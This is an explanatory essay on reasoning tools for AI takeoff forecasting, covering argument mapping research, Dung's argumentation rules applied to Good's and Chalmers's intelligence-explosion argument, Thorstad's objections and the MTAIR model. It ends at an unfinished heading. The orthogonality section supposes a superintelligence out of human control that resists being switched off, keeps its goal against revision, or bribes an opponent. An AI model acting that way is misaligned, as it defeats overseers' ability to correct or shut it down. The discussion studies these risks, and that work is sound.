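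A key assumptions check produces a list with no probabilities. Two people could agree with every entry in the *AI 2027* table and still reach very different forecasts. If both treat the six assumptions as independent, and one gives each a 90% chance while the other gives each 70%, the probability that all six hold is 53% for the first person and 12% for the second.

Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities can also mislead. The assumptions aren't independent, since an AI that could do all of AI research might also find ways to run cheaper experiments. The whole forecast also doesn't fail when one assumption does. If the doublings don't get shorter, for instance, the superhuman coder still arrives, but later. A critic could also make any forecast look unlikely by splitting its assumptions into ever smaller pieces, as with the rows of an ACH matrix.

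Weak evidence for an assumption is a reason to be less sure of it, but it doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong. For example, titotal was right in 2025 that there was poor evidence for assuming each doubling would take less time than the last. On a steady trend, the doubling time would have stayed at 4.5 months, while on the forecast's faster curve it would have fallen to about two and a half months by November 2026. METR's estimate that month was about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR's figure is for tasks that AI completes 50% of the time, not 80%. But growth seems to have been faster than the steady trend and slower than the curve titotal criticised.

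## Does argument mapping improve reasoning?

An argument map shows which premises depend on each other and what each one supports, while a key assumptions check only lists them. Students in courses that teach mapping have made some of the largest gains reported in research on critical thinking. It is less clear that the maps cause these gains, because the courses also include a lot of practice and feedback.

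### How to build a map

In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder put a single main claim at the top of an argument map and the reasons for it underneath. A reason usually consists of two or more premises that work together. Each premise gets its own box and must be a complete sentence that someone could agree or disagree with. Lines between the boxes replace words such as "because" and "therefore".

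Suppose someone says, "The café is closed today, because it's Monday." The stated premise doesn't support the claim on its own, so there must be a hidden one. Davies and colleagues teach two rules for finding it. The "Rabbit Rule" requires everything in the conclusion to appear in some premise, so that nothing appears like a rabbit out of a hat. Neither the café nor being closed appears in the stated premise, so both must appear in the hidden one. The "Holding Hands Rule" requires anything that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion to appear in another premise too, so the hidden premise must also include Monday. The obvious candidate is that the café closes on Mondays.

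A friend objects that today is a public holiday and the café opens on public holidays. The first person replies that it stopped doing so last year, and adds that the lights are off, though they are always on when the café is open. The map now looks like this, with the hidden premise in square brackets:

- The café is closed today.
  - Reason: Today is Monday. + [The café closes on Mondays.]
    - Objection to the hidden premise: Today is a public holiday. + The café opens on public holidays, including Mondays.
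      - Reply to the second part of the objection: The café stopped opening on public holidays last year.
  - Reason: The lights are off. + The lights are always on when the café is open.

Premises joined by a plus sign support the conclusion only together. If the café doesn't close on Mondays, the fact that today is Monday is no reason to think it is closed. But the two reasons are independent, so the dark windows would still be evidence if the friend were right about public holidays. Davies and colleagues find that students often have trouble with this distinction. Students also tend to count each side's mistakes and reject the side that made more, although a bad argument for a claim doesn't make the claim false. On a map, they can cross out the bad reason and see which reasons remain.

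The same method works on a short argument about takeoff: "AI will soon do most AI research, so AI will improve much faster." One hidden premise is that a shortage of researchers is the main thing holding AI back. An argument map puts this premise in its own box, where people who think other bottlenecks matter more can dispute it.

An argument map doesn't show how probable the main claim is. Some software lets users draw thicker lines for stronger reasons, but no rule combines these strengths the way Bayes' theorem combines likelihood ratios. The software also doesn't check whether the claims in the boxes are true.

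### Large gains without a control group

In the late 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and his colleagues at the University of Melbourne built a one-semester course around argument mapping exercises. Students took the multiple-choice California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the course. Van Gelder (2015) reports in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that their scores rose by about 20%, an effect size of 0.87 standard deviations. That gain would take a student from the middle of the original group to about the 81st percentile.

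The course had no control group, so some of the students might have improved anyway. To estimate how much, Álvarez Ortiz (2007) pooled 119 results from 52 studies that had tested students before and after a course. Van Gelder supervised this master's thesis, *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, and his team had already collected much of the data.

| Type of course | Number of results | Average gain per semester |
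|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, with no special teaching of critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 |
| Philosophy | 6 | 0.26 |
| Critical thinking taught by philosophers, without mapping | 16 | 0.34 |
| Critical thinking taught by philosophers, with mapping | 10 | 0.68 |
| The seven mapping courses with the most practice | 7 | 0.78 |

Students in mapping courses gained about twice as much as students in the other critical thinking courses. By 2015, van Gelder had results from 26 mapping courses, many of them unpublished. The average gain was about 0.7 across all the courses and 0.85 for the 15 most intensive. He subtracts about 0.1 for what students would gain from a semester at university anyway, which leaves roughly 0.6 attributable to the mapping course.

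This subtraction compares students at different universities who had different teachers and often took different tests. Students who sign up for a demanding course in reasoning may also be keener to improve. The results might also have depended on van Gelder's talent as a teacher. An outsider who had suspected this taught the course himself and reached a favourable verdict in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*. But van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

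Studies without a control group tend to report bigger gains, but the difference is too small to explain a figure of 0.7. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, covers all kinds of critical thinking teaching. Its average effect was 0.39 in studies that only tested one group before and after, and 0.30 in randomised experiments, according to Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023).

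The California test may be a bigger problem. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* that its two versions differ in difficulty and share some questions, and that its results are hard to interpret. In one project, which reported to the intelligence research agency IARPA in 2013, students taught argument mapping also answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Their gains on these questions were only a third as large as those on the California test.

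### The Princeton seminar

Cullen and colleagues used the LSAT questions themselves and added a comparison group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from real philosophy papers. For the comparison group of 56 other first-year students, the researchers mainly sought out people who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place. This made the groups more alike in motivation, though the researchers couldn't assign students at random.

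Students in the Princeton seminar answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, while the comparison group answered 0.5 more. Dividing the difference between these gains by the spread of scores on the first test gives an effect size of about 0.5. The researchers report 0.71, which is very close to van Gelder's average, but they divided by the spread of the students' gains, while van Gelder's figures use the spread of scores.

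The seminar students had also started 1.5 questions behind, and people who score low on a first test tend to do better on the second even without any teaching. Adjusting for starting scores reduced the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations. That is still a useful gain from one course, but it isn't far above the 0.30 that Abrami and colleagues found for critical thinking teaching in general, although the LSAT may be a harder test to improve on.

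The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays on the same topics by 44 students from a large lecture course. A grader who didn't know who had written them gave the seminar students higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding, with an overall effect size of 0.87. Writing an essay is closer to what an expert does than taking a multiple-choice test. But nobody had compared the two groups' essays before the course, so the seminar may have attracted better writers.

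### Maps, practice or feedback?

The Princeton students received intensive teaching as well as practice with maps. The course aimed for at least ten hours of practice a week, three instructors helped each class of 15, and every student received written comments on every problem set. The comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the maps.

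Better evidence comes from *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback* (2009). Butchart, Forster and colleagues taught versions of one critical thinking course at Monash University in five different semesters. They kept the content as similar as they could and gave students the California test before and after each version.

| Version of the course | Students | Gain |
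|---|---|---|
| Mapping, with automatic feedback | 43 | 0.45 |
| Peer instruction | 40 | 0.40 |
| Mapping, without automatic feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 |

With automatic feedback, the software showed students immediately whether they had put each part of an argument in the right place. Students who mapped without feedback gained hardly more than those in the standard course, even though they used the same program as van Gelder's students. Peer instruction used no maps. The lecturer asked a multiple-choice question, and students voted, tried to persuade a neighbour, and voted again. These students gained nearly as much as those who had mapping with feedback, and slightly more when the researchers measured each student's gain as a share of the possible improvement.

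The groups were small and each version had different students, so the differences between versions could be due to chance or to the students themselves. But if the maps had produced most of the gains at Melbourne, mapping without automatic feedback should have done better than it did.

Practice may explain some of the gap between the universities. The Monash students with automatic feedback spent five to seven hours on mapping exercises, while Melbourne students spent about ten, usually worked in pairs, and had model answers to compare with their own. Melbourne students who practised more tended to improve more, but the correlation was only 0.31, so hours of practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in gains. Keener students may also have practised more and improved for other reasons.

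Van Gelder (2006), who invented the Melbourne course, argues in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* that practice matters more than mapping, though maps make the practice better. He complains that people who try to repeat his results leave out parts of his method. Van der Brugge (2018) reaches a similar view in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, after working on the Princeton study and reviewing a Melbourne project that had mixed results. She thinks mapping probably works as a tool for good teaching. A map shows the teacher exactly where a student has misread an argument, which is harder to see in an essay.

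Later trials haven't settled the question. In *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012) assigned 74 psychology students to an eight-week online mapping course or to no course. The mapping group improved more, but it was also the only group that was taught. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli found that Italian students improved, but the study had no control group. To isolate the effect of the maps, researchers would have to give two groups the same texts, hours and feedback, and have only one group draw maps.

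### Tests closer to intelligence work

IARPA's CREATE programme paid four university teams to build software that would help analysts reason together. One of the teams built TRACE, the flexible online tool mentioned earlier. Monash's BARD and Melbourne's SWARM took very different approaches.

A group using BARD builds a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain events affect which others. For each event, the group enters how probable it is given the events that lead to it. The computer then calculates what the evidence implies, a step that argument maps lack. The network can also account for overlapping evidence, which ACH counts twice. Members first work alone, then revise after seeing each other's work, and a facilitator compiles the group's answer.

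In *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), Korb, Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people either to one of 25 teams using BARD or to work alone with ordinary office software. On three reasoning problems, the teams scored between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations higher. These effects are very large, but each team had six to nine members, and several people would probably beat one person with almost any tool. An earlier experiment by the same project is more informative about the networks because everyone in it worked alone. BARD users still scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher.

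The developers wrote the test problems themselves and chose ones suited to Bayesian networks. Because the problems had correct answers, the results are better evidence about accuracy than scores on a critical thinking test. But people could calculate those answers from information in the problem, which isn't possible for takeoff.

SWARM has much less structure. Members of a group write their own analyses in ordinary prose, comment on and rate each other's, and develop the best one into a joint report. Van Gelder helped lead the project, yet SWARM doesn't require argument maps. Its developers reported that groups using it produced better-reasoned reports than people working alone in their usual way. As with BARD, this comparison can't separate the benefit of the platform from the benefit of having more people.

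SWARM mainly measured the quality of a report's reasoning, not whether its conclusion was right. The university's Hunt Lab, which studies intelligence analysis, later asked a panel of specialists what makes analysis rigorous. In the lab's *Expert Panel Synthesis*, several describe rigour as a feature of the process. One adds that rigour and accuracy should ideally go together, but that this would only show up over many judgements.

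### Experts who already know the arguments

None of these studies tested whether mapping made people's forecasts of real events more accurate. The California test and the LSAT questions measure how well people understand and evaluate arguments written by someone else. A person could get a perfect score on either and still be wrong about takeoff, because a premise was false or because they gave a good argument too much weight.

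Learning to argue better doesn't necessarily teach people more about the subject. A 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer covered 1,235 school and university students who used software designed to support argument in groups. According to Clearing House Unterricht (2023), their skill in argument improved by 0.39 standard deviations, but their knowledge of the subject didn't improve.

The students' gains are unlikely to carry over in full to people such as Erdil and Kokotajlo, who have been arguing about takeoff for years. Much of what the students learned was how to find the structure of an unfamiliar argument. Experts may still have something to learn, since Princeton's students were already very able and van der Brugge concludes that even the brightest students can improve a lot at reading and understanding arguments. But no study described here tested specialists on their own subject.

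The findings about feedback and combining evidence seem more likely to apply to experts. Experts make mistakes in probability too, so a Bayesian network could help them work out what their own estimates imply, even if the estimates are poor. Maps could also help them find hidden premises, but this is an inference from how maps work, and no experiment has tested it on experts.

Feedback is harder to arrange for the takeoff question because nobody has a model answer, but an opponent can still say whether a map represents their argument correctly. If Erdil mapped Kokotajlo's case and Kokotajlo mapped Erdil's, each could correct the other's map, and either might discover he had been attacking a premise the other doesn't hold.

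## What does a map of the intelligence-explosion argument settle?

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long. Philosophers have split it into premises and disputed them, and at least one writer has mapped the dispute in a form that a computer can evaluate. The argument is a good test of what a map can do when nobody has a model answer to compare it with.

The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, far better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine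 by 2000.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote out the steps behind Good's "unquestionably". He uses three terms. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

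1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

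One of Chalmers's arguments for premise 1 is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. Premise 2, the extension premise, relies on people building AI by a method that they can keep improving. Sexual reproduction isn't such a method, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Neither is brain simulation, because greater accuracy only brings the simulation closer to the original brain. But companies now build AI with machine learning, and engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

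Premise 3, the amplification premise, contains Good's idea. Chalmers supports it by repeating one step. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and AI₀ whoever built it. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so it can build a system, AI₂, that is more intelligent than any AI₀ could build. AI₂ can then build a more intelligent AI₃, and so on. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as AI₀.

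The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Chalmers says that in a critic's place he would challenge the assumption behind the repeated step, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, each generation would improve on the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

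Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. His argument doesn't strictly need "intelligence" either, which helps because many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Any ability will do if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with that ability, and if it brings other important abilities along. His example in 2010 was programming, and *AI 2027* describes a plan that roughly matches it.

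Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups. First, there may be no ability that keeps increasing itself in the way the argument requires, because of diminishing returns or because humans are already near some limit. Second, such an ability may exist but improve few others, so that programming ability explodes while the ability to make peace stays the same. Third, there may be defeaters, such as a lack of motivation or active prevention, which Chalmers considers most likely to stop an explosion. But he regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle in the first group, and most of the later argument has been about this.

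His evidence against diminishing returns is brief. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important.

### Which arguments stand?

Once people have attacked premise 3, defended it and attacked the defence, a reader needs a way to work out which arguments still stand. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed one in 1995. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (Robinson, 2021) explains his method and applies it to a maritime intelligence problem for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

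Dung's rules ignore what the arguments say and look only at which ones attack which. A set of arguments can stand if it meets two conditions:

- No argument in the set attacks another argument in the set.
- If any argument attacks a member of the set, some member attacks it back.

Take four arguments from the takeoff dispute. A is the amplification premise, reduced to the claim that each generation builds a better one until there is superintelligence. D is diminishing returns. P is the proportionality thesis. C is the complexity brake, a name that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave in 2011 to the idea that intelligence gets harder to understand the further researchers go into it. Now add the attacks one at a time, keeping the earlier ones:

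| New attack | Largest set that can stand | Does A stand? |
|---|---|---|
| D attacks A | {D} | No |
| P attacks D | {P, A} | Yes |
| C attacks P | {C, D} | No |
| P attacks C | {P, A} or {C, D} | In one set only |

In the first row, no argument counters D, so A is rejected. P then defeats D, and A is accepted again without any new support. C defeats P, which restores D, so A is rejected again. So far, the side that added the latest argument has won each time.

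In the last row, P and C attack each other. {P, A} passes the test because P attacks both D and C, and {C, D} passes because C attacks P. No larger set passes, and the rules give no basis for choosing between the two. A cautious reader who accepts only arguments in both sets would accept none of the four, while a generous reader who accepts any argument in at least one set would accept all four, including the ones that contradict each other.

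### Knox's map of the same debate

Knox published a map of this debate with a commentary, *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*. The map includes Good's and Chalmers's arguments, and a program evaluates it by rules of this kind. Knox found the amplification premise the most contentious part.

Knox starts with the premise and the objections to it attacking each other, which leaves two sets standing, one with the premise and one with the objections. Knox then adds Chalmers's replies: an AI+ that greatly values creating its successors would overcome a lack of motivation, a ban probably wouldn't last, there are probably enough resources, and the proportionality thesis answers diminishing returns. With these replies, only the set with the premise stands. Adding the complexity brake as an attack on the proportionality thesis reverses the result. If the thesis also attacks the brake, there are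 two sets and, in Knox's words, "no clear answer".

The reversal doesn't follow from Dung's rules if the first conflict stays mutual. Once C has removed P, the amplification premise can still attack D, so {C, A} stands as well as {C, D}. Knox's single result requires either that D attack A without A attacking D, as in the table, or that C attack A directly. If every conflict Knox calls mutual is drawn with attacks in both directions, the final map has three sets: {P, A}, {C, A} and {C, D}. A's presence in two of the three doesn't make it two-thirds likely, because the number of sets depends on how someone drew the arrows.

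Choosing the direction of that arrow assigns the burden of proof. If only D attacks A, a believer must give up the premise until somebody defends it, but if they attack each other, the believer may keep it until somebody refutes it. Erdil and Kokotajlo could easily disagree about this without noticing that they had drawn different maps.

Knox also draws bans and resource shortages as objections to the amplification premise. Chalmers counts both as defeaters, and his premise already says "absent defeaters", so neither would contradict it. They belong further down the map, as objections to the forecast that superintelligence will arrive. Someone certain that governments will stop AI research can still agree with Good about what would happen if they didn't.

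### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against the premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is real and that AI may come close to the human level. He disputes that intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The growth has to be sustained, and he thinks defenders underrate how hard that is. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve described the past quite well, but, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day, when Patel announced his change of mind about superintelligence, the population was still finite.

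Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, and they belong in different places on the map.

His first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This assigns the burden of proof without attacking any premise, so it is a reason to make the arrow from D to A one-way and to treat a deadlock as grounds for low confidence in an explosion. A defender can reply that the claim is extraordinary only to someone who starts with a low prior for it. That returns the dispute to priors, which both Dung's rules and ACH leave out.

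The second is diminishing returns itself, supported by evidence. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. He argues that diminishing returns come from the problems themselves, so they would remain if AI replaced the human researchers. On the map, the evidence strengthens D and counts against P.

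The third reason, bottlenecks, attacks A differently. If a program can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit and the rest not at all, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Research may be similar. Even if each AI is a proportionately better designer than the last, somebody still has to mine materials and build chip factories. The proportionality thesis is about the ability to design, so it doesn't answer this objection. If bottlenecks are added to the map as a fifth argument that attacks A, then A is defeated in both of the deadlocked sets, whether P or C is right. A is restored only if defenders answer the bottlenecks argument separately, for instance by showing that AI can improve a great deal on existing chips.

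Physical constraints, the fourth reason, go in the same place. Chip designers are running into problems with heat, cost and the size of atoms. Chalmers answers that human thinking is probably far below the physical limits on intelligence. That may be true, but Thorstad only needs the constraints to slow growth, which they could do long before anything reached a limit.

The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. This challenges the argument for A that infers growing intelligence from growing hardware. It is a weaker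 objection to the view that the gains will come from better algorithms.

Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so steady growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already pointed out that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, and that the argument is only interesting on a measure that matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. There is no agreed measure of that kind, so neither side can settle much with the chess figures.

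Thorstad is most convincing on the Turing example. It is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it provides little evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving AI. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers. These points don't show that the proportionality thesis is false, but they leave it with very little support.

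Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, whose model divides the effort put into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. To predict an explosion, Bostrom assumes that the difficulty falls as AI becomes more capable. He bases this on past progress in computing, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteenfold figure shows, so the history suggests that improvement was getting harder.

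### What defenders have said since

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, answer Thorstad and other critics in two ways. First, they separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and defend the weak one, arguing that it is much easier to support but nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an abstract for a talk, also concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but defends the idea that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in dangerous ways.

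On a map, this replaces premise A with a weaker one that most of Thorstad's objections don't apply to. He said himself that diminishing returns may not matter much to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. The change is reasonable, but it gives up much of what Good claimed. Someone who used "intelligence explosion" to mean the strong version has conceded that version at this point, perhaps without realizing it.

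Their second answer defends the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when fast growth can occur. The reasoning behind such models is simple enough to map. Transistor counts kept doubling while research got eighteen times harder, because companies added researchers to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, the AI supplies the researchers. If their number and quality rise faster than the difficulty does, progress speeds up even though each discovery is harder than the last. A defender can therefore accept everything Thorstad says about fishing. This reply is an objection to the arrow from D to A, because diminishing returns defeat the premise only if they are steep enough.

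Another dispute is whether the AI can supply the researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author imagines copying Ava, a talented engineer at a leading company. The copies arrive with no new ideas, but they can retrain and develop some, whereas a company that hires instead has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic replies that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots. The critic agrees that the first few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, so the two disagree about what happens as more are added.

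Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* partly supports each side. Ord shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time, the kind of curve von Foerster drew, is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If building and testing a new model always took at least a month, such growth would be impossible. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity, so ruling out the extreme case still allows an explosion in the ordinary sense.

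Critics also have new material. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey published in July, reports formal results suggesting that AI which trains only on its own output gets worse instead of setting off an intelligence explosion. It adds that current systems lack research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on. This fits Thorstad's section on bottlenecks better than his section on fishing. According to the survey, however, none of the results limits what AI could achieve by improving itself within bounds while people choose the direction, which is roughly what the leading companies already do.

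### Two senses of "intelligence"

Good's proviso about docility leads to a second argument, for the conclusion that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

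Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, like a human's but greater, which includes the ability to think about whether one's goals are worth having. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument isn't valid.

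Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. As long as it thinks only about the board, it is no threat. To become dangerous, it has to think beyond the game and realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. But if it can think that broadly, why would it never consider that some things matter more than Go?

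Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI might well question its goal without changing it. Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its current goal. An AI could therefore have all the general intelligence that Müller and Cannon ask for and still keep its goal. Häggström doesn't claim to have ruled out that there are objective moral truths, which a superintelligence might discover and be moved by.

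His argument seems stronger. People do sometimes revise their goals after thinking about them, as Müller and Cannon say, but this shows only that some minds work that way. The argument about danger requires just one superintelligence that doesn't revise its goals in this way.

The map shows how little Müller and Cannon's objection has to do with takeoff. Knox draws it as an undercut, which attacks the step from premises to conclusion but leaves the premises alone. Even if Müller and Cannon were completely right, an intelligence explosion would be as likely as before. But takeoff speed does matter to Bostrom's original argument, which, as Knox notes, relies on one project reaching superintelligence so quickly that it can suppress all its rivals. Thorstad's objections to fast growth would therefore weaken that argument even if Müller and Cannon were wrong.

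### Weights, timing and degrees

Mapping identified the main premise in dispute. Thorstad, who thinks an explosion improbable, and Chalmers, who thinks it deserves to be taken very seriously, could both accept the first two premises, at least for the sake of argument, and agree that the difficulty starts with the third. The map also separates similar objections. Diminishing returns and bottlenecks would both slow progress, but a reply to one may not answer the other.

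What it can't do is say which of two deadlocked arguments is stronger. Dung's rules treat the Turing example and decades of figures on transistors as equals, since each is one box with one arrow. Robinson describes an extension that gives every argument and every attack a probability. Going back to the first three attacks in the table, suppose that D's attack on A succeeds with probability 0.5, P's attack on D with probability 0.6, and C's attack on P with probability 0.7. A survives if D's attack fails, or if it succeeds but P removes D and C doesn't remove P:

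0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.59

These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which disagreements matter most. If D's attack instead succeeds with probability 0.9, A's chance of surviving falls from 59% to 26%. The steepness of diminishing returns then matters more than the dispute between the proportionality thesis and the complexity brake, which the plain map left unresolved. The calculation assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, and they probably don't. The 59% is the chance that A survives these particular objections, not the chance of an intelligence explosion.

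Timing is a bigger gap. Chalmers stipulated that "soon after" means within decades and "before long" within centuries, because he wanted a conclusion that was hard to deny. His argument could therefore succeed and still leave all three takeoff hypotheses open. If AI that can do most AI research arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045, Chalmers would be right, and so would the people who predicted a persistent bottleneck. He does give a reason to expect a shorter interval, since AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain, but this isn't part of the proof. Knox found it hard to map claims about future events when the plausibility of those claims depends on the order and timing of the events.

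The boxes also don't show degree. "Returns diminish" is true whether each generation's gain is half the last one's or 99% of it. Starting from a 10% gain, the first case levels off at about 21% above the starting point, while the second passes a hundred times the starting point at the 65th generation. The map shows both cases as box D, with the same arrow pointing at A.

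## What happens when the disputed points are put into a numerical model?

With numbers, researchers can distinguish mild diminishing returns from steep ones. They have tried both attaching probabilities to the boxes of a map and writing an equation for the feedback loop.

### A map designed to hold probabilities

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, with lines showing how they bear on each other. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to turn this kind of diagram into a working model. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), moves from general beliefs about intelligence, through stages that include takeoff, to the ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

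The team used Analytica, a program for building quantitative models out of nodes and arrows. Each node is a hypothesis or an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the probability of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. For example, an arrow runs from the date when AI reaches human level to the number of breakthroughs still needed. Someone who expects an early date should also expect that few breakthroughs are needed, even though the early date doesn't cause the number to be small.

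*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post the team published in 2021, divides takeoff into four questions:

- Will there be an intelligence explosion, with AI speeding up AI progress until growth is almost vertical over a wide range?
- Will AI's abilities jump around the human level even without self-improvement, for instance because the last missing part makes all the others work?
- How fast will the world economy grow once the technology is mature?
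- Will many systems have similar abilities, or will a few be far ahead?

The team then filled in the answers it thought three well-known disputants would give, based on their public statements, and added a generic sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human level | Yes | No | No | No |
| Growth of the economy | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
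| Ability spread among many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing people's answers to separate questions is more informative than sorting them into "fast" and "slow". Christiano usually counts as a believer in slow takeoff, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that there will be an explosion. They disagree about whether a jump comes first and whether one project gets far ahead. Hanson and the sceptic give the same answers to three questions, but Hanson, unlike the sceptic, expects the economy to double in weeks or months.

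### One path through the takeoff module

The path starts with machines that can do almost all the economically useful information-processing that people do. In the model, an explosion in software follows if three conditions hold:

1. Further improvements in intelligence don't get harder at an exponential rate or worse.
2. There is no ceiling on intelligence or its practical uses just above the human level.
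3. Further improvement depends mainly on intelligence, and not on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

Suppose a user gives the first condition a probability of 80%, the second 90% if the first holds, and the third 50% if both hold. The probability of an explosion by this path is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. With these invented numbers, the third condition is more worth arguing about than the first, because raising the third to 90% would bring the result to 65%, while raising the first to 100% would bring it only to 45%.

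The model assumes that economic growth accelerates along with AI's abilities if there is an explosion. The leading project may also find it easier to stay ahead, because rivals have less time to copy it. But all the projects could speed up together, so an explosion doesn't guarantee a single winner.

If there is no explosion, the economy moves to a new, faster, steady rate of growth. The team wanted to estimate this rate mainly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, then adjust it for how hard further improvements are. Before the adjustment, they estimated that the economy would double every few days or weeks. That is extremely fast for the branch without an explosion, and the estimate rests on two past cases. Someone who expects a persistent bottleneck would have to rely on the adjustment to lower the growth rate.

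The model's link from AI ability to economic growth is also rough. The team acknowledged that regulation and slow politics could delay growth or even cause periods of stagnation while AI keeps improving. The model would therefore be a poor fit for a takeoff that is fast in the laboratory but slow in the economy, like the eight-month example earlier.

### What the team left unfinished

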